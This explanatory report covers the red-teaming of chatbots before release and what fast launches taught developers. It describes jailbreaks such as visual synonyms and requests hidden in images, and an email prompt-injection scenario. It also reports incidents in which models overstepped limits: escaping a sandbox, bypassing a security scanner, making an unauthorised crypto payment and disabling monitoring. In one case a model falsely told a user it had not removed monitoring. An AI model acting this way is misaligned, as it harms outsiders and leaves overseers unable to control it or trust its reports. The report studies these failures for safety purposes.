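# Red-teaming by employees and early users before a chatbot's release, and what fast public launches have taught

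## What red-teaming before release is, and how a chatbot reaches the public

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its faults. Chatbot developers have their own employees and outside experts do this before a release, and many also let a limited group of early users try the system. The findings can lead a developer to retrain the chatbot, add protections, remove a feature or delay the launch.

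For example, red-teaming revealed that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes in speech and answers in speech, could imitate a user's voice without being asked, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and protections, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) includes a recording of the fault from a test session. Partway through an answer, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice much like the tester's. This happened rarely, but a machine that can copy a caller's voice could easily be used for fraud.

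OpenAI had a remedy in place by August 2024, when only a limited group of users had the new voice mode. It trained the model on sample answers in a few preset voices made with voice actors. It also built a classifier, a separate program that checks the audio as the model produces it and cuts it off if the voice is not the chosen one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, but about 4 in 100 of its alarms were false in English conversations and about 5 in 100 in other languages. The model itself still has the weakness, according to the card.

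### Model, system, safeguard and jailbreak

The weakness remains in GPT-4o because OpenAI fixed the fault in the system around the model, not in the model itself. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model plus the filters, instructions, tools and interface around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. GPT-4o can still slip into a user's voice, but the system ends the conversation when that happens.

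Testers therefore have to know whether they are attacking the model or the product built on it. Microsoft tests both. Its staff probed GPT-4 on its own and later probed Bing Chat, the search chatbot that Microsoft built on it, with the entire search experience in scope. According to *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the Bing Chat testers found new risks even though they already had a list from the work on the bare model.

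A safeguard is anything a developer adds to prevent harmful output or actions. Some are built into the model through methods such as refusal training. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to decline when a user asks it to identify a stranger from a voice recording. Others are separate from the model, such as the voice classifier or monitoring that flags abusive accounts so that staff can close them.

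A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Testers of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, found one kind that needs no technical skill. They got around the defences against sexually explicit pictures by using what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, words for innocent things that look like the forbidden thing. Similarly, a user might ask for ketchup to get a picture of blood. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system.

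### What counts as red-teaming

The best-known official definition of AI red-teaming comes from an order on AI safety that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines it as a "structured testing effort" that looks for an AI system's flaws and weak points, often carried out in a controlled environment and together with the developers. According to the definition, dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this testing, and the flaws range from discriminatory output to behaviour nobody foresaw. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records, but researchers still define red-teaming in nearly the same terms.

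That wording leaves a lot open. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Some instructions amounted to little more than "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which an AI attacker worked from varied instructions. The wording changed how often the attacks succeeded, which suggests that a red team's report depends partly on what the team was asked to look for. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with more successes, and those with explicit definitions of harm with fewer.

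An evaluation, by contrast, is a repeatable test with fixed inputs and a scoring rule. In a typical example, OpenAI checked voice identification by giving a set of requests to two versions of GPT-4o and counting correct refusals. An early version scored 83%, and the deployed version scored 98%. Red-teaming cannot produce a comparison like that, because no two sessions are alike. But an evaluation covers only faults that somebody has already thought of.

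Red-teaming and automated evaluation inform each other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describing red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. The paper also notes that automated attacks have blurred the line between the two. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a newer problem for both methods because it may change how the model behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

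Three other practices are close enough to cause confusion:

- In a beta test, people outside the company use an unfinished product for their own purposes. They run into faults without hunting for them. These are the early users of a chatbot.
- A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to anyone who reports a fault, often in a product already on sale. Some red-teaming also takes place in public contests for prizes, so the border is soft.
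- Monitoring after release means watching production traffic, the conversations real users have with a released system. It can reveal a failure rate, the share of conversations in which a given fault occurs. It can also reveal a fault only after a user has met it.

Intent only partly distinguishes these practices. Microsoft's testers of Bing Chat played malicious attackers, but they also played ordinary users to see whether harmless requests could lead to harmful answers.

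### From training to general release

A chatbot usually reaches the public in six steps: training, internal use, outside testing, limited preview, general release and updates. Training starts with weeks or months of computation on huge amounts of data. Developers then refine the model's behaviour and test it, repeating both until they are satisfied with the results.

Internal use comes next. In employee testing, the developer's own staff use or attack an unreleased system. Everyday use of this kind is also called dogfooding. Internal deployment goes further by having the model do real work inside the company. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about this step.

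Outside testers, who may include governments, then get access under the developer's terms. Since June 2026, the US government has asked developers, under a new order, to let it examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this is voluntary, which leaves a gap in government testing if a major developer declines.

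The later steps are easiest to follow with DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI opened to users slowly, releasing numbers along the way. In the spring of 2022, Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that about 400 people had access, a mix of employees, board members, academics and artists. In May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced that up to 1,000 more people a week would be admitted from a waiting list. A beta release followed in July, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page. This is a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and makes a decision before each one. In a mass release, anyone who signs up gets access, with no waiting list or cap on numbers. Either can serve iterative deployment, the policy of releasing early and often and learning about risks from real use.

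| Step | Who has access | Numbers on record | Source | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The team building the model | No public count | None | Yes, by retraining or discarding the model |
| Internal use | Employees | More than 20 Microsoft specialists on GPT-4, then more than 50 on Bing Chat | Frontier Model Forum | Yes, apart from anything the model has already done |
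| Outside testing | Invited experts, sometimes a government | 23 for DALL·E 2; 41 for GPT-4; more than 100 for GPT-4o | Vox; Frontier Model Forum; OpenAI | Yes, by ending access |
| Limited preview | Early users | About 400 for DALL·E 2, then up to 1,000 more a week | Vox; Jang | Access yes, shared outputs no |
| General release | Anyone who signs up | At least 700 million people a week across the leading AI systems, as of February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | Access yes, effects no |
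| Updates | Existing users | The same public | None | Usually, by restoring the earlier version |

In practice, these steps can overlap. GPT-4o's outside testers began in March 2024 on versions still in training, and some were still testing when the system card came out in August. Updates also restart the process on a small scale. Microsoft notes that developers change AI applications faster than ordinary software, sometimes by rewriting the hidden instructions a model receives, and concludes that one round of red-teaming is not enough.

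The last column of the table needs some caution. As long as a developer runs the model on its own computers, it can watch for abuse, limit use, close accounts, change safeguards or withdraw the model. A government can also make it suspend access, as the US administration did with an Anthropic model that had advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. But withdrawing a model does not remove what users have already made with it, and DALL·E 2's first users had made more than 3 million images by the middle of May 2022. It also does not erase what rivals have learned from seeing the model. OpenAI warned in its risk document for DALL·E 2, quoted by Vox, that even a harmless preview might spur others to invest in similar technology.

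A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training has set inside the network. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what people with a copy can do without the developer's knowledge, including removing safeguards, retraining the model for another purpose and passing it on. The paper also acknowledges benefits, including private use and independent auditing. The developer cannot undo the release and, although it can publish a corrected version later, nobody has to switch to it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes checks before such a release even more important.

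### Where the practice comes from

The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it used red teams to test the security of classified systems.

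Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018. Red-teaming methods had to change somewhat for chatbots. Conventional software normally responds to the same attack the same way each time, but a language model may refuse a request once and comply on the next try, so testers have to repeat their attacks. They also have to look for stereotypes and false statements as well as stolen data and break-ins. OpenAI ran its first red-teaming campaign with outside researchers in 2022, for DALL·E 2, after more preliminary risk assessments for earlier models. One of the 23 researchers' main suggestions was to open the system only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI did so. Microsoft has since extended its own team with an External Red Team Alliance, which funds outside work on safety testing on six continents.

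Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have lost part of the original purpose of red-teaming. Military red teams challenged a plan before anyone carried it out, while AI companies mostly test a product that already exists. The criticism has some merit, because a team that receives a nearly finished chatbot can report that it imitates voices but is badly placed to ask whether anyone should have built it. The DALL·E 2 campaign is a partial exception, since its testers' advice shaped the release.

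A public launch is also a test, and a far larger one. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, defended the DALL·E 2 preview to Vox by saying "There's a lot you can't predict", and a few months later the company opened ChatGPT to everyone. The public would probably have found the imitated-voice fault soon enough, given how many people talk to ChatGPT. Red-teaming mainly let OpenAI find it earlier, and spared some users from hearing a machine answer in their own voice. With other faults, such as real help with a weapon, the first sign after a launch might be the harm itself. Any comparison of the two methods therefore has to establish which of the faults found by structured testing would have emerged after release anyway, and how much harm and expense each method involves.

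## Testing by employees

A developer's own staff are usually the first to find a chatbot's faults. Some employees belong to an internal red team, which reports its findings to the people who can fix the system. Others use the unreleased system for their own work, or out of curiosity, and report whatever goes wrong. Companies have published much more about their red teams than about this everyday use by employees.

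### How an internal red team works

The fullest public account is Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. The team tested models on their own as well as assistants, plug-ins and other applications. In 2021 it mostly looked for conventional security holes, and over the following years it gave more of its attention to harmful content.

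Staff can often get deeper access than any customer, but Microsoft's testers rarely needed it. In four of the five cases that the paper describes in detail, they sent requests through the kind of interface that ordinary developers use. More technical attacks use the numbers inside the network to calculate an input that will break it, which takes a lot of computing power and full access to the model. The team found that simple tricks often work just as well or better. Real attackers also tend to choose simple methods.

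The team describes every threat in the same five parts: the system under attack, the actor whose role the tester plays, the methods, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. For example, the system might be an assistant that summarises a user's email, and the actor a scammer. The scammer's method is to send an email with hidden instructions, which the assistant follows by showing the user a malicious link. The weakness is that language models struggle to tell their operator's instructions from the data they process. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install harmful software. The description also includes the exact steps so that somebody else can repeat the attack.

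The actor can also be an ordinary user, as in the Bing Chat tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it.

Next, somebody has to rate the fault. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the company's Bug Bar, a set of categories and severity levels for security holes and harmful content. Security holes are fairly easy to rate because testers can usually reproduce and explain them. Harmful answers are harder to rate because a tester may not know how often the same request would produce one, why it happened or which other requests would do the same. People also disagree about what counts as harm, so the company needs a detailed policy before anyone can score the answer.

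Microsoft's red team finds faults, but the product teams have to fix them, so whether a fault gets fixed depends partly on those teams' time and priorities. Testing and repair can alternate until the system withstands a wide range of attacks, as they did for Phi-3, Microsoft's family of small language models. Repeating the tests matters because a repair can introduce a new fault.

### Microsoft's 100 products

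Two of the published cases had almost nothing in common except the way the team described them.

| Part of the threat | Vision model | Video service |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that takes a picture and text, and answers in text | An application that processes video with generative AI |
| Actor | A user who wants forbidden content | An attacker |
| Method | Put the request into the picture | Upload a specially made video file |
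| Weakness | Too little safety training | An outdated software component |
| Impact | Content that could help with illegal activity | Access to internal resources |

The vision model usually refused when testers typed a request for illegal content, but it often complied when the instructions were in the picture. Testers who used only typed requests would have missed this. The fault in the video service was a well-known kind of security hole, unrelated to the AI model. The service relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the rest of the network.

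Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from their work, and in the first they recommend starting from a harm that could plausibly happen and working backwards to the attacks that might cause it. Which attacks are worth testing depends partly on what the model can do. Larger models can often read encoded text, for example, so an attacker can hide a request by encoding it, but testers would learn little from trying this on a small model that cannot read the encoding. The setting matters too, since a model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping someone write a story.

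Red teams also have to look for harms that no existing benchmark measures. In one operation, the team tested whether a leading language model could be used for fraud. It used prompts to get the model to go along with the aim, gave it information about persuasion and connected it to speech software. The team ended up with a working demonstration of an AI scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

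By this time Microsoft had too many AI products to test by hand, so the team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates attacks, varies them and scores the answers. Automation also makes it practical to repeat an attack many times and estimate how often it succeeds. Repetition was important when testing an image generator for gender bias. Testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

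Scoring is the weak point of automated red-teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an AI judge could recognise hate speech but was less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they needed specialists. Microsoft's researchers have since become more sceptical, and the 2026 report describes "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of AI judges, which can lead to unreliable conclusions about a system's safety.

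Other judgements call for emotional intelligence. In long conversations with chatbots, Microsoft's testers posed as people who had lost a loved one or intended to harm themselves. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for identifying risky answers. The job can also be hard on the testers, who see a lot of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers need mental health support and a way to step back from the material.

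The final lesson is that nobody will ever finish securing an AI system. A more realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. In early 2025 Microsoft's team still considered most models cheap to jailbreak.

Most of this experience comes from chatbots and assistants that did little on their own. Microsoft has since expanded the work, and its red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. The team now attacks newer features such as memory, where an attacker might plant a false fact for an assistant to remember in later conversations. More than 3,000 engineers attended the company's workshops on foreseeing attacks on AI agents.

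Even so, the red team probably tests only a small part of what Microsoft ships. From July 2025 to June 2026 the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and the answers determine which requirements it has to meet. The red team concentrates on new technology and serious risks. Many of the other products are presumably tested mostly by the people who built them.

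### Everyday use and Google's test of Bard

Employees can test a chatbot through everyday use without knowing how to attack it. They use roughly the product that customers will get, and a button or form lets them flag a bad answer immediately. The development team then decides which reports are serious and retries the same requests after making a change. A large company can involve far more people this way than any red team has.

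Google had its employees test Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on a large scale in early 2023. CNBC reported in February that chief executive Sundar Pichai had asked employees to spend two to four hours each with the chatbot. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, asked them to rewrite its bad answers, saying that Bard "learns best by example". Google told staff to keep the answers polite and neutral and not to describe Bard as a person. If Bard gave legal, medical or financial advice, they were to give the answer a thumbs-down and leave the rest to the development team.

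In March, Pichai thanked 80,000 employees for taking part, according to CNBC. If each spent the two hours requested, that would be 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work for one person. Google did not say how many faults they found.

Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one tester had called Bard a "pathological liar" in internal discussions. Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third that its answers about scuba diving could get someone seriously injured or killed. One employee asked the company not to launch Bard.

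Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March as an experiment, with a waiting list. Bloomberg reported that a manager responsible for AI governance had overruled her team's risk assessment, which found that Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided on a limited launch with disclaimers and stronger protections.

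The staff test clearly found faults, but it is much harder to say what it fixed, because Google did not publish Bard's failure rate before and after the rewriting. A company can also release a product after its own staff report a serious fault. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that some of its testers thought seemed slightly off.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which internal use led the company to stop and make changes. The case involved an unreleased model that, OpenAI had announced in May, disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. The model was designed to work on its own for very long periods. A limited group inside OpenAI then used it under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that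 OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught.

One failure occurred during an internal OpenAI test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model being tested found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly. To do so, it had to get out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. It kept trying where earlier models had given up, and found a weakness after about an hour.

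OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but several contestants had already seen it, so OpenAI could not undo the leak. Six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one from a rival model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak was harmless and even useful to the contestants.

In another case, the model was working on a problem and found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to get them. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model bypassed the scanner and disclosed this in its comments to the user.

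Both cases exposed a limit of safeguards that check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions or asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Over hours or days, a model can take many steps that each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new evaluations. Models that did better on these also behaved more safely in actual use, according to the company.
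- It trained the model to keep following instructions through long sessions, after finding that its models tended to lose track of them.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.
- It made it easier for users to inspect a long session and see what the model had done.

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model explored other computers on OpenAI's network without a good reason and tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop, but the command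 timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. In the several weeks between then and the July account, it saw no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards. The first version of the monitoring was deliberately cautious, and the company has kept adjusting it to reduce needless interruptions.

OpenAI sees the episode as an argument for iterative deployment, and it is a fairly good one. The company's evaluations had missed the failures, a small, closely monitored group of users exposed them, and OpenAI acted before giving more people access. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI does not say how many people used the model, how often it misbehaved or how many situations it reran. The reruns also covered failures the company already knew about, and some may not have reproduced the original behaviour, because the model's actions vary and OpenAI could not recreate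 every situation exactly.

### What employees find and what they miss

OpenAI's staff had several advantages over an outside tester with a few days of access. They gave the model difficult, open-ended work and let it run. A test that ended after 20 minutes would have missed the escape from the sandbox, which took an hour. They could also read the model's written reasoning, review whole sessions and recreate the conditions in which something had gone wrong, and few outsiders can do all of this.

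But employees tend to resemble each other. Microsoft's red team once tested a model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The model's refusals held up surprisingly well outside English, even though the training for them was entirely in English. The team could not say whether they would hold up in less widely used languages. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* conceded that finding many of the most dangerous faults requires expertise, languages or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own".

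Another problem is that people who build chatbots know how to phrase a request and are quick to suspect a made-up answer. The Google employee who saw that Bard's diving advice was dangerous evidently knew something about diving, but a beginner might have followed it. Professional testers can play a beginner or a person in distress, but they still know they are talking to a machine that makes mistakes.

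Staff may also keep quiet because they want the product to succeed or worry about their jobs. The comments about Bard suggest that some will speak up anyway, at least when many colleagues are complaining too. Microsoft has recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

Finally, a red team can hold only a limited number of conversations. If 50 testers have 100 conversations each, they have about a 5% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Millions of users would encounter it within days. More than 50 specialists tested Bing Chat before its release in February 2023, but it still produced abusive answers soon afterwards, and Microsoft had to limit its use. The Decoder, a news site about AI, found it odd that the company later presented Bing Chat as an example of extensive red-teaming. A company-wide test like Google's, with 80,000 people,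 produces more conversations, but the employees of one technology company are still not much like the public.

### When internal use can harm outsiders

If an unreleased chatbot gives an employee a bad answer, the damage usually stays inside the company. This is less true of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. An agent can affect people outside the company while it is still being tested.

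In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later began publishing its cases of misalignment, in which a model does something its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted. The list had 19 entries by mid-October, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

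In one case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had initially blocked its access. In another, a model needed money to complete a task and made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models' written reasoning included questions about permission or ethics before they went ahead.

Another AI model graded the hospital task. It did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem and marked some of the answers correct. Grades can shape how a model behaves later. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that OpenAI's agents may have learned to cheat by being rewarded whenever the scoring program failed to detect it.

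Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, around the time OpenAI was dealing with its long-running model, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The cryptocurrency payment, for example, took place on 26 June and came to light in September. The July account was right that monitoring had caught serious failures, but other models were misbehaving unnoticed at around the same time. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misalignment to all its evaluations and to all reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores.

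In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

But monitoring can fail. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from routine coding work that October. One agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it misapplied an earlier instruction not to send messages. Another removed the monitoring from a program while moving it to a new setup, then told the user that it had not. OpenAI thinks this could be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence but has no satisfying explanation. A company that relies on monitoring to make internal use safe needs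 to ensure that its agents can't disable it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also from October, describes similar cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or reached data it was not supposed to have. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. According to Fortune, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

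A test can be riskier than a release, because testers sometimes remove safeguards to see what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately running without their usual protections against hacking, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

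The obvious remedy is to keep unfinished models offline, as OpenAI now does during training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. The company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A fast stop would not have helped with the cryptocurrency payment, which nobody noticed for more than two months. Keeping models offline also makes the tests less realistic, because an agent will then first use the live internet in real use, when mistakes may do more harm.

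In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This gives staff some time to examine a model before it helps to build its successors. But the wait is a voluntary experiment and applies to only one kind of internal work. Two weeks is also shorter than both companies took to notice some of this year's incidents, so the delay will help mainly if Anthropic's staff use it to look hard for faults.

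## Testing by outside experts and paid crowds

Developers bring in outside testers partly for knowledge their own staff lack, such as how nerve agents work or how a chatbot's Farsi compares with its English. They also want credibility, since a company's judgment of its own product is less convincing than an outsider's. Some campaigns use a few dozen specialists, while others pay hundreds of people online or invite thousands of hackers to a convention. In every case the developer controls what the outsiders can see, and much of the criticism of outside testing concerns this control.

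### How a campaign works

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs a campaign, meaning a round of testing with a defined scope. The company's staff set the initial priorities for what to test, because they have seen the early evaluation results and know which new abilities to expect. Outside testers can then refine or broaden those priorities. Ideally, each area of testing comes with a question about who might harm whom, and how. For example, testers might ask whether the model makes it cheaper or faster to exploit software flaws, or whether it is overconfident or invents citations when answering medical questions.

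These questions determine whom the company recruits. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL·E 3, a later image generator, experience with misleading pictures and bias mattered more. A company can recruit individual specialists, academic groups or firms that sell red-teaming. Testers' languages, ages and home countries may matter as well as their professions. Where legal problems or trade secrets rule out outsiders, employees can do the testing.

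Next, the company chooses which version the testers will see. Ahmad and colleagues set out four levels of access:

| What testers get | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model without safeguards | Reveals raw abilities early enough to influence training | Hard to use, and unlike the product that customers will get |
| An unreleased model with some safeguards | Allows tests of refusals and of abilities added late in training | Still less protected than the finished product |
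| An unreleased model with safeguards in both model and system | Allows tests of filters and other outer protections | May lack the monitoring and account bans that follow a launch |
| The released system | Includes every protection that real users face | Users already have it, so any harm may have begun |

Early findings can go out of date before launch because the developer keeps changing the model. A very early version can also be hard to test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that experts found it hard to bring out the behaviour they were looking for in the base model, the network before any training to follow instructions. The company therefore concentrated on later versions.

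Testers then receive instructions and a way to reach the model. The instructions might describe known weaknesses and existing safeguards, list the most important risks and explain how to report a fault. In an exploratory campaign, testers are mostly free to try what they like, whereas a structured campaign assigns them particular threats to act out. The interface also affects how they test. Someone using the ordinary product will behave roughly like a customer, while someone with programming access can send requests automatically. OpenAI has also used special platforms that display several answers to the same request side by side.

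For each finding, testers usually record the request and the answer, the type of harm, a risk rating and their reasons for the rating. OpenAI's staff then check the finding against the company's policies. Some answers clearly break a rule, but others aren't covered by any rule, so the company has to write one or decide how the model should behave.

This testing takes a lot of time and money, so OpenAI tries to turn the results into evaluations it can repeat cheaply. Testers of DALL·E 3 found gaps in the defences against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests like some of theirs. A language model writes the image requests that DALL·E 3 receives, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model refused forbidden requests or made them acceptable. Testers also noticed that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, a common way of encoding data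 as text. OpenAI then built evaluations of whether one model could encrypt or compress a text so that another could recover it.

OpenAI also used outside testers for o1, a family of models designed to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), they examined the models' resistance to jailbreaks, responses to people planning attacks, scientific advice and ability to do AI research.

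### Anthropic's crowd study

Very different groups of people tested chatbots in three older campaigns. The models are long obsolete, but the campaigns remain useful because a lot of information about them is public.

The earliest of these studies, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Most came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers held conversations in sets of five, usually on different topics, and tried to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. At every turn the assistant gave two answers and the worker picked the worse one. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (failure) to 4 (great success).

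The researchers compared models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each size came in four types:

- a plain language model, shown one sample conversation so that it would act as an assistant;
- the same model, shown 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless;
- a model with rejection sampling, which generated 16 answers and gave the worker only the two that a scoring program rated least harmful;
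- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, to produce answers that the scoring program would rate highly.

Anthropic had trained the scoring program on the workers' choices between answers. The company needed many of these choices, so nearly half of all the attacks were on a single model, the largest one with the 14 samples.

Rejection sampling resisted attacks best, but often by being evasive, which makes a chatbot less useful. By the scoring program's measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest did as well as rejection sampling. That result needs some caution because Anthropic had trained these models to score well on the same program. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

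The 14 sample conversations made little difference, which surprised the researchers because their earlier evaluations with fixed inputs had suggested that the samples worked well. They suspected that the fixed inputs were less hostile than what a persistent person would write, which is a good reason to have people do the testing.

The study also showed some weaknesses of a paid crowd. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid most workers by the task, $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, so they had a reason to hurry. Some reused one template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. The models' training data included computer code, but nobody attacked the models' ability to write it. Anthropic's staff found an attack missing from the crowd's data, which was to ask the assistant to play a malevolent character.

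Another problem was deciding which attacks had worked. Three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, and their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Judging some answers also required an expert, because a crowdworker can tell that a chatbot has agreed to explain how to build a bomb, but probably not whether the explanation is right.

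### The GPT-4 experts

OpenAI recruited specialists in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare to test GPT-4. It began approaching them in August 2022, when the model finished training, and more than 50 had taken part by the launch in March 2023, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. (The Frontier Model Forum's count is 41.) They tested early versions of the model and later ones with safeguards still in development.

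Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and OpenAI had paid most of them about $100 an hour. If that was typical, the testers spent between 500 and 2,000 hours in total. Google's company-wide test of Bard may have taken at least 80 times as many hours, but probably few of the employees had the expertise to assess a chemical weapon.

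Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. When he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it also found somewhere to have the compound made. According to the GPT-4 technical report, however, testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, although it readily modified known ones. The two accounts may be compatible, since suggesting a compound is easier than working out how to make it.

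The testers also compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines. In some cases it shortened research on unconventional weapons by several hours without loss of accuracy. Many other answers were vague, impractical or wrong, especially the longer ones. Comparing a chatbot with search engines is more informative than listing its alarming answers, because it adds little danger if it only repeats what a quick search would find.

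In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was bad at exploiting them. It was better at writing convincing fraudulent emails when the tester supplied background on the victim. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found that GPT-4 made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. She also found open stereotypes about marginalised groups, even in later versions. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only tester from Africa, got prejudiced answers about particular groups.

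OpenAI acknowledged that most of its testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that many came from universities or the technology industry. It thought this had probably affected what they looked for and how they interpreted it. Gollo's and Pakzad's findings suggest that testers from a wider range of backgrounds would have found more problems.

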